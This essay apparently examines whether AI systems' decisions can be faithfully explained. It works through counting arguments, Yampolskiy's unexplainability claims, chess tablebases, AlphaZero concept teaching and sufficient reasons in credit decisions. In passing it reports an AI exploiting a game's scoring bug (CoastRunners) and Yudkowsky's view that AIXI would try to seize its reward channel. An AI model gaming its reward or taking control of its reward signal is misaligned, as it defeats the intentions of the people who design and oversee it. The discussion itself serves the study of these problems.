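For most useful systems, the world model is likely to be by far the longest part. A route planner's objective, "shortest travel time", takes three words, but the planner also needs a map and traffic records. Karnofsky's sketch relies on a dataset he describes as larger than any human can process. Yudkowsky lists several parts of the sketch that remain unexplained, including the world model and the parts that work out what the user wants, plan without checking every possible action, and explain the result to the user.

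Someone who knows a city well can predict many of a route planner's suggestions from the words "shortest travel time". But to predict the rest, they need an explanation that includes any relevant facts in the planner's data that they don't know, and any errors in those data. A complex environment may therefore require a long explanation even if the goal is simple.

Real systems also miss the optimum. Yudkowsky notes that Google Maps does not check every possible route. Planners can use weighted A*, a search method that saves time by guaranteeing only that the route is within a known factor of the best one. The route it returns then depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the goal. Yudkowsky also says that researchers took about thirty years to get a program that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves, and that they still had no way to compute the shortest solution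 for every position, although anyone can check exactly what a given sequence of moves does. He expects the same of more general AI systems, whose answers would depend on the utility function and on which answers the algorithm can easily reach.

Departures from the optimum need not make the explanation much longer. If a page of code produces them, adding that page to the explanation makes it faithful again. Patternless departures make it much longer, because the explanation has to list each one.

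For example, suppose a system can face a million different situations, has ten possible actions in each, and departs from the best action in 1% of them. The text has to identify the 10,000 exceptions among the million situations, which takes about 81,000 bits. It also has to state which of the nine other actions the system takes in each, and that needs another 32,000 or so. The list comes to about 112,000 bits, or 14,000 characters, while a full table of actions would take 3.3 million bits. In general, with N situations, q actions and a fraction d of exceptions, the list takes about N × (H(d) + d × log₂(q − 1)) bits, where H is the binary entropy function from the previous section. For a million situations and ten actions this gives:

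| Share of exceptions | Number of exceptions | Length of the list | Share of the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 15,000 bits | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 112,000 bits | 3.4% |
| 10% | 100,000 | about 786,000 bits | 24% |
| 50% | 500,000 | about 2.6 million bits | 78% |
| 90% | 900,000 | about 3.3 million bits | 100% |

The saving is gone at 90%, because a system that picked among the ten actions at random would choose the best one about a tenth of the time. No other notation could do much better for typical exceptions, since the formula counts the possible lists.

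The list also gets longer as the number of situations grows, but the description of a perfect maximiser does not. If 1% of situations are exceptions, the list reaches eight million bits, the length of a thick book, at about 71 million situations. A system that takes in text or images can face far more situations than that. If even a small share of its actions depart from the optimum without a pattern, a complete explanation is again too long for anyone to read.

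Without the list, the utility function and the other parts still predict 99% of the example system's actions. But by the argument of the previous section, any text that predicts 99% of the actions of a typical policy with the same numbers of situations and actions needs about 3.2 million bits. The 1% of actions that the shorter explanation gets wrong may still matter a great deal. In Nim, one wrong move from a winning position lets a perfect opponent win.

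### Does an explainable system have to decide worse?

Yampolskiy said that an AI limited to explainable decisions would make worse decisions, and that this could affect safety.

This reply assumes that a system has to make worse decisions to be explainable. An exact maximiser doesn't have to, because its explanation identifies its actions as the best ones according to the utility function and the world model. Making the actions worse would only lengthen the explanation, which would then have to account for each departure from the best action.

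To rescue the reply, Yampolskiy would need the further premise that the best decisions are incompressible even for an interpreter that already has the utility function and the world model. For whole policies, this is false whenever a program can compute the best action, because the loop that compares the actions is a short description of the policy. Where several actions are equally good, the system can follow a simple tie-breaking rule without worsening its results. Nim also meets Yampolskiy's standard for an ideal explanation, which is a proof that the decision is correct. The proof above takes one paragraph and covers 32.5 million winning positions.

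Yampolskiy's reply is stronger when the world model is the long part of the system. Suppose people insist on an explanation no longer than a book, but an accurate model of the relevant part of the world would fill a library. A system with a book-length model would predict less accurately and probably make some worse decisions. Limited computing time could have a similar effect. When no method has time to find the best action, a complicated set of learned shortcuts might do better than a method that fits on a page. Either effect would support Yampolskiy's view that explainability can reduce performance. But both depend on the task, and we can't tell from the number of possible AI systems how much performance is lost, if any.

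### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

People may be unable to predict what a maximiser will do next even when they have a short description of it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves in their heads. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, points out that if they could, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. But they knew what its search was looking for, so they could predict that its moves would tend to lead to wins.

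The article illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. An observer with no idea what Deep Blue will play might give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The observer is equally uncertain about the next move of either player, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it is probably stronger than the observer realised, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

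According to the article, an observer can be so sure of the result without knowing any of the moves because knowing that Deep Blue searches effectively for wins gives them information that their move-by-move probabilities don't contain. This information is new to them only because they can't work through all the consequences of their beliefs. With unlimited computing power, they could follow every line of play to the end, and their beliefs about the moves would already determine their beliefs about the result.

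Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. But a superintelligent system is by definition smarter than any person.

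This argument shows at most that no unaided person could predict all of the system's decisions. It doesn't rule out predicting many of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance. It also doesn't apply to someone with a copy of the system, who could run the copy and read off the next action without understanding how the system chose it. The argument also fails where people already know the best play, an exception that *Vingean uncertainty* makes for very simple, closed domains. For example, a person who knows the binary rule and the tie-breaking rule can predict every move of the perfect Nim player, even though no machine can play better.

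Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as related to unexplainability but not the same. Under the definitions used here, the difference depends on the interpreter. A complete description of a chess program can be a faithful explanation for a computer that can run it. A person with a pencil cannot use the same text to predict moves, because they cannot carry out the search. The obstacle is the amount of computation rather than the length of the text, so the counting argument does not apply.

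An explanation that predicts a system's results but not its actions can be accurate about the results, though it is not faithful in the strict sense. Yampolskiy grants that people can usually predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the intermediate steps. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated worlds. Nobody can predict the details of these worlds without running the simulation, but some become predictable at a coarser level of description. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that anyone who knew the values of the first superintelligent systems could roughly predict what the world would look like, because such systems could arrange matter to suit those values.

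The usefulness of such a prediction depends on whether the utility function covers everything people care about. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI system trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, which exploited a bug to get a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. Anyone who knew how the game awarded points could have predicted a high score, but few people would have predicted the circles. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. Someone who knows only that a system will reach its goal doesn't know which path it will take.

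### A short definition that nobody can read

AIXI is an extreme example of a system whose short description would not help a person understand its decisions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it in a few lines as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all of them.

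In the 2012 exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky objected that nobody could make AIXI's plans readable, because its world model includes programs that represent the world in every possible way. One program might represent it as atoms, another as quarks, and another in terms no human has thought of. The programs all have to predict the next observation, but they need not share anything else. AIXI's prediction adds up contributions from all of them, and its plans are bare sequences of outputs, so there is no single picture of the world to show a person who asks why it chose an action.

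Strictly speaking, AIXI has no faithful explanation, because no computer can carry out its infinite sum, so no program could act as the interpreter. A version that limits the length and running time of its programs would have a faithful explanation, which would still be short and just as unhelpful to a human reader.

People can still predict something useful from AIXI's definition. Yudkowsky writes that a specialist can see from the equations that AIXI would try to take control of its reward channel. This doesn't require reading any of the representations inside the world model, just as Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would win without predicting its moves.

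Karnofsky replied that AIXI was not typical of software. Google Maps shows its route on a map, where people can check it, even though it does not represent a journey as people do and a printout of its calculations would mean little to anyone. That reply is fair for route planners, because people can compare the results with roads they know, but the comparison may be harder for more powerful systems. Yudkowsky notes that when Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the complete answer to "why?" is a search tree with billions of move sequences. If a planning system claimed that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, people could not even verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

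A utility function can also be longer than it looks if the system represents the world in unfamiliar terms. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of John Wentworth's essay *Alignment as Translation*, a powerful AI system's concepts might not match human ones. The system might, for example, use detailed low-level simulations. Suppose its goal is to maximise the number of healthy patients. The phrase is short for people, but if the system's world model contains only simulated molecules, someone has to define "healthy" and "patient" in terms of molecules, and the definition could be very long. The newsletter says the methods Wentworth considers reduce the amount of translation needed, but none provides the first translation between the two sets of concepts.

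### Inferring the goal from behaviour

If nobody has written down a system's utility function, the system's behaviour alone cannot determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this holds even for an observer who already knows the system's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. They treat a policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward function into actions. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always follow the policy.

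Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward function doesn't work either, if simplicity means description length. A short program can reconstruct the policy from any combination that produces it, so no combination can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But some combinations that are useless for understanding goals are about that short. One is a planner that ignores the reward function, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does.

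Preferring the simplest description of a system does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. A Nim player that always wins from winning positions could have a reward function that favours winning and a planner that picks the best move, or a reward function that favours losing and a planner that picks the worst move by that standard. The two descriptions have almost the same length and predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these results depend on the programming language used to measure length. One could invent a language in which the true combination of planner and reward function has a one-character name, but choosing that language would require already knowing the true combination.

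None of this prevents faithful explanation in the sense used here. All of these combinations give the same actions, so any of them correctly predicts what the system does as long as the system stays the same. The differences matter if the system changes. If engineers replaced the perfectly bad player's planner with a good one, that player would start losing on purpose, while a player whose reward function favoured winning would keep winning.

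Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people, whose biases make them fall short of their own goals in complicated ways. They argue, without a proof, that any reasonable account of a person's goals and biases would be considerably longer than the shortest description of the person's behaviour, partly because it would have to state how strong each bias is. If an AI system's engineers wrote its utility function and planner as separate pieces of code, people can read both instead of inferring them from the system's behaviour.

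### Do trained systems belong to the class?

Many modern systems don't have those separate pieces. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function and use it during training to adjust the weights of a neural network. The finished network can run without calculating any rewards. Training favours networks that score well in the situations they encounter during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will choose the highest-scoring action in other situations, or that it contains anything like Karnofsky's loop. The reward function is therefore a short description of what the engineers trained the network to do, and it may only approximately describe what the network does.

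The goal may also take a long text to specify. Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Armstrong and Mindermann cite arguments from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics that human values are complex. If those arguments are right, a utility function that fully captured human values would itself need a long text.

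People can partly test whether a particular system comes close enough to maximising a short utility function. If testers pick 1,000 situations at random and the system takes the best action in all of them, they can be 95% confident that it departs from the optimum in less than about 0.3% of situations of that kind. They learn much less about situations that rarely or never come up in such a sample. They also need to know the best action in each situation they test. For Nim, they can calculate it with a minute of binary arithmetic, but nobody knows how to calculate it for most of the problems people want AI systems to solve.

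## Chess endings: a short description that people cannot always use

Computers have worked out the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. The results fill terabytes of disk space, but a short program can produce all of them. In some of these positions, even a grandmaster who has looked up the best move cannot explain why it is best.

### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase is a database that covers every arrangement of a given set of pieces. For each position, it gives the result if both sides play perfectly, and usually the number of moves to some goal such as checkmate. A chess program with a tablebase doesn't need to search ahead in these endings, because it can look up the position after each legal move and pick the move with the best result. Kings count as pieces, so king and rook against king is a three-piece ending.

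Programs build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which starts at the end of the game and works backwards. The program lists every position and marks the ones where the player to move is in checkmate as lost. Next, it marks a position as won if the player to move has a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position. Then it marks a position as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a won position. It repeats the last two steps until it can mark no more positions. The positions still unmarked are draws, because neither player can force a win from them.

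For example, suppose White has a king and queen, Black's lone king stands on c8, and White can move the king to c6. Black then has only two legal replies, and the queen gives checkmate after either one. The program works through these moves in reverse. It marks the two checkmates as lost for Black, then the positions just before them as wins for White. Both of Black's replies lead to those wins, so the position before Black replies is lost for Black. The original position is therefore a win for White in two moves.

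Captures and promotions change which pieces are on the board, so the program needs the tables for the resulting endings before it can finish the current table.

### From a few pages of code to 18 terabytes

Syzygy, the first complete set of seven-piece tables that anyone could use for free, appeared in 2018. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

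Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables, and Lichess does not expect a full set soon. In 2025 it put part of them online, covering positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. According to Lichess' *Op1*, these make up only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach.

The longest forced wins have also grown with the number of pieces. The table counts moves until conversion, which means checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion:

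| Pieces | Positions | Size of the Syzygy files | Longest win found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes | 243 moves |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes | 517 moves |
| 8 | 38 quadrillion | about 2 petabytes (estimate) | 584 moves |

If one counts to checkmate instead, the seven-piece record is 549 moves. *Eight-piece tablebases*, an article on Chess.com, describes Haworth's Law, a pattern in which the record roughly doubles with each added piece, which would put the eight-piece record at about a thousand moves. But the longest win the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found was 584 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). A post on TalkChess says that two independent programs confirmed that length. Most eight-piece positions are still unsolved, so there may be longer wins.

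A table with "win", "draw" or "loss" filled in at random for each of the 424 trillion positions would almost certainly take about 84 terabytes, whatever the compression method. The Syzygy files hold the real results, along with information about distances, in less than a quarter of that space. An earlier set from Moscow State University, which records the number of moves to checkmate, takes about 140 terabytes.

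The tables' description length is much smaller than any of these sizes, because a program can generate them using only the rules of chess, a way to list positions and the loop that works backwards. Written without concern for speed, the program should fit in a few pages of code. If it took 100,000 bits, the Syzygy files would be about 1.5 billion times as long. The counting argument shows that most tables with 424 trillion entries have no short description, but this one does because the rules of chess determine every entry.

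The description of a perfect player also has to state what counts as perfect, just as the description of any utility maximiser has to include its utility function. Syzygy aims for the quickest winning capture or pawn move, or checkmate if that comes first. A player that follows it might take a rook and give checkmate on the third move, when one that seeks only the quickest checkmate would have finished on the second. Under tournament rules, either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so the 517-move win does not count as a win. Each of these choices takes only a sentence or two to specify.

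### Logical depth

Description length does not measure how long it takes to compute the answers from the description. The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description, or from one only a few bits longer. The definition allows the extra bits because a slightly longer program may run far faster.

An object is deep if it has a short description but every description of about that length takes a long time to run. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it almost at once. A random string is also shallow because its shortest description is essentially a copy of the string, which is quick to print.

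The seven-piece tables at least look deep. Generating the Syzygy set took five months, and one of the two machines ran 384 threads at once and had more than a terabyte of memory. A person who examined one position per second would need about 13 million years to get through them all. But these figures only show that the known method is slow, and nobody has proved that a quick one is impossible. In the game of Nim, someone who only knew how to work backwards from the end could think that a table for very large heaps was deep, until they learned the binary rule that gives each answer in about a minute.

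A program a few pages long can generate the endgame tables but takes months to run, while the finished tables take up 18.4 terabytes and give an answer almost at once. Chess engines fall in between, and they now play endings so well by ordinary search that tablebases improve their results only slightly. But someone who wants to understand the best move needs a description that is both short and quick to use, and a short program doesn't guarantee that such a description exists.

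### Endings with rules and endings without

King and rook against king is an ending where people have such a description. By a standard count that takes the board's symmetry into account, it has at most about 37,000 positions for each side to move. Textbooks reduce it to a few rules like these:

- Use the rook to confine the enemy king to part of the board, and make that part smaller whenever possible.
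- Bring your own king closer, because the rook cannot force checkmate alone.
- When the kings face each other with one square between them, check from the side with the rook to force the enemy king towards the edge.
- If the enemy king attacks the rook, move it far away along the line it is guarding.
- If the kings are not lined up and it would help for the opponent to move, make a waiting move with the rook.

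A beginner can learn these rules in a lesson or two. They do not always give the fastest checkmate, so they are not a faithful explanation of a player that always finds it. But perfect play needs at most 16 moves, so someone who follows this shorter explanation and takes somewhat longer still wins well within the fifty-move limit.

Other short rules have turned out to be wrong. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by taking up a defensive position that the bishops could not break. Tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate.

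People have also learned new rules from tablebases. When each side has a king, queen and rook, the player to move wins in about two thirds of positions, and whoever gives the first check usually wins. That is far from a complete explanation, but a player can remember and use it. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books on endings based on detailed study of tablebases.

Nobody seems to have found rules that a person could follow to play the longest wins, although such rules may exist. In the 517-move win, a queen and knight play against a rook, bishop and knight. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Positions from real games can be hard too. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one bishop move drew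 a position from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov.

Rules that are nearly right may not help much in a long win. If a set of rules picks the right move 99% of the time and each mistake throws the win away, the chance of playing 517 moves without a mistake is about 0.6%. This is a worst case, since many mistakes in real endings only delay the win, but in some extreme positions only one move keeps the win.

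Yampolskiy recognises that his ideal explanation, a proof, may be too long for anyone to check. A proof of the 517-move win would have to answer every defence, in an ending with hundreds of billions of positions. The retrograde program is a short description of how to produce the proof, but a person would still have to trust the computer that ran it.

### Can a person understand a system with more states than a brain?

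Yampolskiy's second pigeonhole argument is about human minds instead of texts. He first made it in work on the space of possible minds and repeats it in his 2019 paper. A human mind has a finite number of possible states. There are infinitely many possible minds, so some have many more states than a human mind. He concludes from the pigeonhole principle that people can never fully understand those minds.

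The pigeonhole principle shows that a human mind cannot have a different state for every state of a much larger system. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only if understanding a system requires a separate mental state for each of its states. He doesn't defend this assumption, and a simple counter shows that it is false.

A 1,000-bit counter is a row of 1,000 binary digits that goes up by one at each step. It has 2^1000 states, a number with 302 digits. One rule explains them all. Starting from the right, each 1 changes to 0 until the first 0, which changes to 1. If there is no 0, every digit changes to 0. Anyone who knows this rule can write down the state that follows any given one, even if they have only ever thought about a tiny share of the states.

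The same rule explains a counter of any length, including one with more states than a human brain. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even if each could only be on or off, it could have far more than the 2^1000 states of a 1000-bit counter. But a counter has more states than the brain if it has more bits than it takes to record the brain's complete state.

A system with far fewer states than a brain can also be impossible to understand. A machine with 40 bits of memory has about 1.1 trillion states. If the next state for each one is chosen at random, the machine typically has no description much shorter than the full list of its transitions, which takes about 44 trillion bits. That list would fill more than five million of the thick books from the first section, so no person could learn how the whole machine behaves.

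So the number of states is a poor guide to whether people can understand a system. That depends on whether some rule short enough to learn and quick enough to use covers all the states. If no such rule exists, Yampolskiy's conclusion holds, but one has to show that by some means other than counting states.

The pigeonhole principle also limits how many systems a person can tell apart. A brain with S possible states can have a different state of understanding for at most S systems, so in a class of more than S systems, some must share a state. This is the original counting argument with a brain in place of a book, and it has the same limitation.

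Yampolskiy adds that human short-term memory holds about seven items, while a machine could hold a trillion. He also compares people with finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. A finite automaton cannot check whether every opening bracket in an arbitrarily long text has a matching closing one, because it eventually runs out of states to count with. Both comparisons are about carrying out a computation. A person who would lose count in a long text can still understand the rule for matching brackets and, with enough paper, apply it. But the person would still have limited time, which is what makes the chess tables hard to use.

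### Information, difficulty and self-reference

Yampolskiy quotes José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado, who in 1998 introduced K-incomprehensibility, a measure of how difficult something is to understand. They wrote that description length measures how much information objects contain, "but not the complexity to understand them". They also distinguished their measure from computational complexity, which concerns how long something takes to compute. A computer can check whether a string's difficulty is within a given limit, according to the passage Yampolskiy quotes, but no program can do that in general for description length.

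If this distinction is right, Yampolskiy needs a further argument to infer that something is incomprehensible because it is incompressible, or comprehensible because it is compressible. The chess tables contain little information beyond the rules of the game, yet parts of them baffle grandmasters.

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado meant their measure to capture good explanations that are hard to learn. An explanation can be hard to discover but easy to follow once someone has found it. For example, few players would work out the binary rule for Nim from watching perfect games, but most people could learn to use it from a page of text. For AI systems, researchers have to discover the explanation, while the people who read it only have to follow it.

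Yampolskiy also cites Arthur Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem. Charlesworth asked whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if such software can exist. By his account, the theorem implies that no agent, human or artificial, can meet a rigorous, deductive version of the challenge of comprehending itself. The obstacle is self-reference, as in Gödel's theorem, so unlike the pigeonhole argument, it doesn't depend on how many systems there are or how long their descriptions are. The theorem doesn't rule out people understanding systems simpler than themselves, such as a program that plays chess endings, or learning about a system by testing it.

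Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. This does not follow if an explanation only has to let someone else recover the system's behaviour. Programmers can write a program that prints its own complete source code. The program needs no understanding of itself to produce this printout, which is a faithful explanation for any interpreter that can run it.

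### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Experiments can partly answer whether people can learn from a system that plays better than they do. AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines search with a neural network whose weights hold whatever it learned about good play. Unlike a tablebase, it has no list of correct answers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in that network that were new to people and then teach them to four grandmasters.

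AlphaZero's network turns each position it evaluates into a long list of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers and wrote each pattern as a vector, or list of weights. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same position. They then used an optimisation method to find a vector, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that gave the preferred lines higher scores. Each vector was a candidate concept, although it had no name or description in words.

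Next they tested whether each candidate could be taught to another network. They collected positions that were strong examples of the candidate and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on AlphaZero's moves in them. If the weaker version did not get better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new examples, they dropped the candidate. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced each remaining candidate's vector better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of those left, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both tests.

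Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three stages. They first tried to find the best move without help, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
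| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. They are consistent with sets of 12 puzzles for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those were the sizes, the players gained five, three, two and one correct answers, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, so they still missed more than half of the puzzles after the teaching. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles or from an easier final set.

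The journal *PNAS* published a version of the work as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Its significance statement, which New Savanna's *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025) reproduces, describes what the grandmasters learned as "machine-unique knowledge". The novelty test gives this some support, but it only compares AlphaZero's games with a sample of human games, and a grandmaster might know an idea that rarely appears in those human games.

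The experiment is evidence that people can learn something from a network that plays better than they do. It is much weaker evidence about how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that another network had already learned. The discarded candidates don't settle that question either, because some may have been real concepts that were hard to teach and others meaningless patterns that the optimisation happened to find.

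The grandmasters received a few dozen examples, not a faithful explanation of AlphaZero. Years of chess study helped them see what the examples had in common. A beginner could look at the same positions and moves and learn almost nothing.

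## A credit decision: explaining one output instead of the whole system

Someone whose mortgage application is rejected usually wants to know why, rather than how the lender's system makes every possible decision. In Yampolskiy's example of such a single-decision explanation, a neural network takes in a hundred descriptors of an applicant and outputs approval or rejection. Listing all hundred features and the network's weights would not be very useful, so the system might name only the one or two most important features. Yampolskiy calls this inaccurate because the other features all contributed, and the decision could have been different if only the top one or two had counted.

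In principle, one can hold the two named features fixed for each applicant, vary the other 98 in every possible way, and see whether the decision ever changes. If it never does, the two features settle the decision, even though the network used all hundred in its calculation.

### Features that settle the decision

A set S of input features is a sufficient reason for a model f's output on an input x if f gives the same output for every input that agrees with x on the features in S. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 point, regardless of its content. Someone who knows the reason can predict the decision without error for every input that shares those features, but learns nothing about other inputs.

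Suppose a lender uses a points score instead of a network. Two yes-or-no features are worth 40 and 30 points, the other 98 are worth a quarter point each, and the lender approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant with both main features already has 70 points, so the lender approves them regardless of the other 98. Naming those two features explains the approval with complete accuracy.

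An applicant with the 40-point feature but not the 30-point one needs 20 more points, which takes at least 80 of the small features. A sufficient reason for approving this applicant has to name 81 features. The same score produces four kinds of case:

| Applicant | Decision | Shortest sufficient reason | Features named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the 40-point feature | Rejected | Lacks that feature | 1 |
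| Has both main features | Approved | Has both | 2 |
| Has the 40-point feature, not the 30-point one, and at most 79 small ones | Rejected | Lacks the 30-point feature and 19 of the small ones | 20 |
| Has the 40-point feature, not the 30-point one, and at least 80 small ones | Approved | Has the 40-point feature and 80 of the small ones | 81 |

So Yampolskiy's objection to naming two features is right for some applicants and wrong for others, even under the same scoring rule. The small features always contribute to the score, which ranges from 70 to 94.5 for applicants with both main features. If the lender had to explain the exact score, a sufficient reason would need all hundred features. But the output in Yampolskiy's example is a yes-or-no decision, and a feature that affects the score may be unable to change that decision.

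The number of possible systems doesn't limit how short these reasons can be. A hundred features have 2^100 subsets, so 100 bits are always enough to identify a reason for an applicant who knows their own details, however large the network is. In the worst case the reason consists of all hundred features. That reason is accurate, but the applicant learns only that someone with an identical form would get the same answer.

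### Short rules with long reasons, and long rules with short ones

Now suppose the lender approves applicants who have an even number of the hundred features. That rule is a faithful explanation of the whole system. Yet a sufficient reason for any single decision must cover all hundred features, because gaining or losing any one of them changes whether the total is even and so reverses the decision.

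A sufficient reason is only one way to explain a single decision, and it is a poor one for this rule. A rejected applicant would find "you have 47 of the features, and 47 is odd" more helpful. That explanation is short because it uses the rule for the whole system.

Conversely, a system that nobody can compress can still make decisions that are easy to explain. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with an unpaid court judgment and decides all other cases from a table filled in by coin flips. With 99 other features, a faithful explanation of the whole system would almost certainly take about 2^99 bits. But for every applicant with an unpaid judgment, that one feature is a sufficient reason for the rejection.

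If coin flips decided every case, nearly all the reasons would be long. A reason could leave out five features only if all 32 combinations of their values gave the same decision, and the chance of that is one in 2^31. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five, so on average fewer than 4% of applicants would have a reason that leaves out five features.

| Rule | Explanation of the whole system | Shortest sufficient reason for one decision |
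|---|---|---|
| Points score | About a page | 1, 2, 20 or 81 features |
| Even number of features | One sentence | Always 100 features |
| Court judgment, then coin flips | About 2^99 bits | 1 feature for half of all possible forms |
| Coin flips only | About 2^100 bits | At least 96 features for about 96% of forms or more |

Longer reasons also predict the decision for fewer forms. The two-feature reason in the points score covers a quarter of all possible forms, while a 96-feature reason covers only 16.

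### Explanations that work near one input

Rao defines a local explanation differently, as any sufficiently short function that stays close to the system's output for inputs near a given one. Under this definition, the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate as the best global one (Lemma 3.14), because a function that stays within some error everywhere also does so near each applicant. This holds for the even-number rule too, since its one-sentence explanation works near every input.

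Rao makes a much stronger claim about smooth functions in Theorem 3.15. Suppose the slope limit is L, the allowed error is δ and the neighbourhood has radius r. According to the theorem, a local explanation's length grows only like the logarithm of Lr/δ, whereas some functions of d inputs need a global explanation whose length grows like (L/δ)^d. Rao concludes that this explains why LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to one output, can be more tractable than global methods.

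The proof works for neighbourhoods of radius at most δ/L. Within that distance the output can't change by more than δ, so stating the system's output for the applicant is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into about (Lr/δ)^d smaller regions and describes a program that finds the right region and returns its value. But Rao counts only the bits that specify r, δ and L, not the values the program has to return. The construction with peaks from the section on smooth functions also works inside a neighbourhood if the peaks are small enough to fit, so some functions need explanations whose length grows like (Lr/δ)^d there too.

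The part of the theorem that still holds is little help to an applicant. With a slope limit of 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the neighbourhood extends only 0.1 from the applicant's data. The explanation "People almost identical to you get almost the same score" is then accurate, but it is true of every system in the class and doesn't identify the features that mattered. The two-feature reason in the points score is more informative because it remains true however much the other 98 features change.

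### The cost of finding a reason

A short reason may exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time. Barceló and colleagues analysed this problem for linear models such as the points score, for decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the input, and for neural networks. They used complexity classes, which group problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size:

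- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems where suitable evidence lets a computer confirm a "yes" in polynomial time.
- **coNP** contains the problems where suitable evidence lets a computer confirm a "no" in polynomial time.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also get instant answers to NP problems.
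- **#P** contains the problems of counting how many pieces of valid evidence there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any complete problem in the last four classes, and most researchers believe that there is none. The results for explanations are:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
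|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given features are a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a shortest sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the fewest changes that reverse the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Count the approved inputs when some features are fixed | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

Strictly, the complexity classes in the second and third rows apply to yes-or-no versions of the tasks, such as "is there a sufficient reason with at most five features?" The counting task is easy for decision trees in the sense that it can be solved in polynomial time.

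For a linear model, the computer ranks the features by how much they contributed to the decision, then selects them in that order until the remaining features can no longer change the decision. For an applicant with both main features, it selects the 40-point feature, then the 30-point one, and stops.

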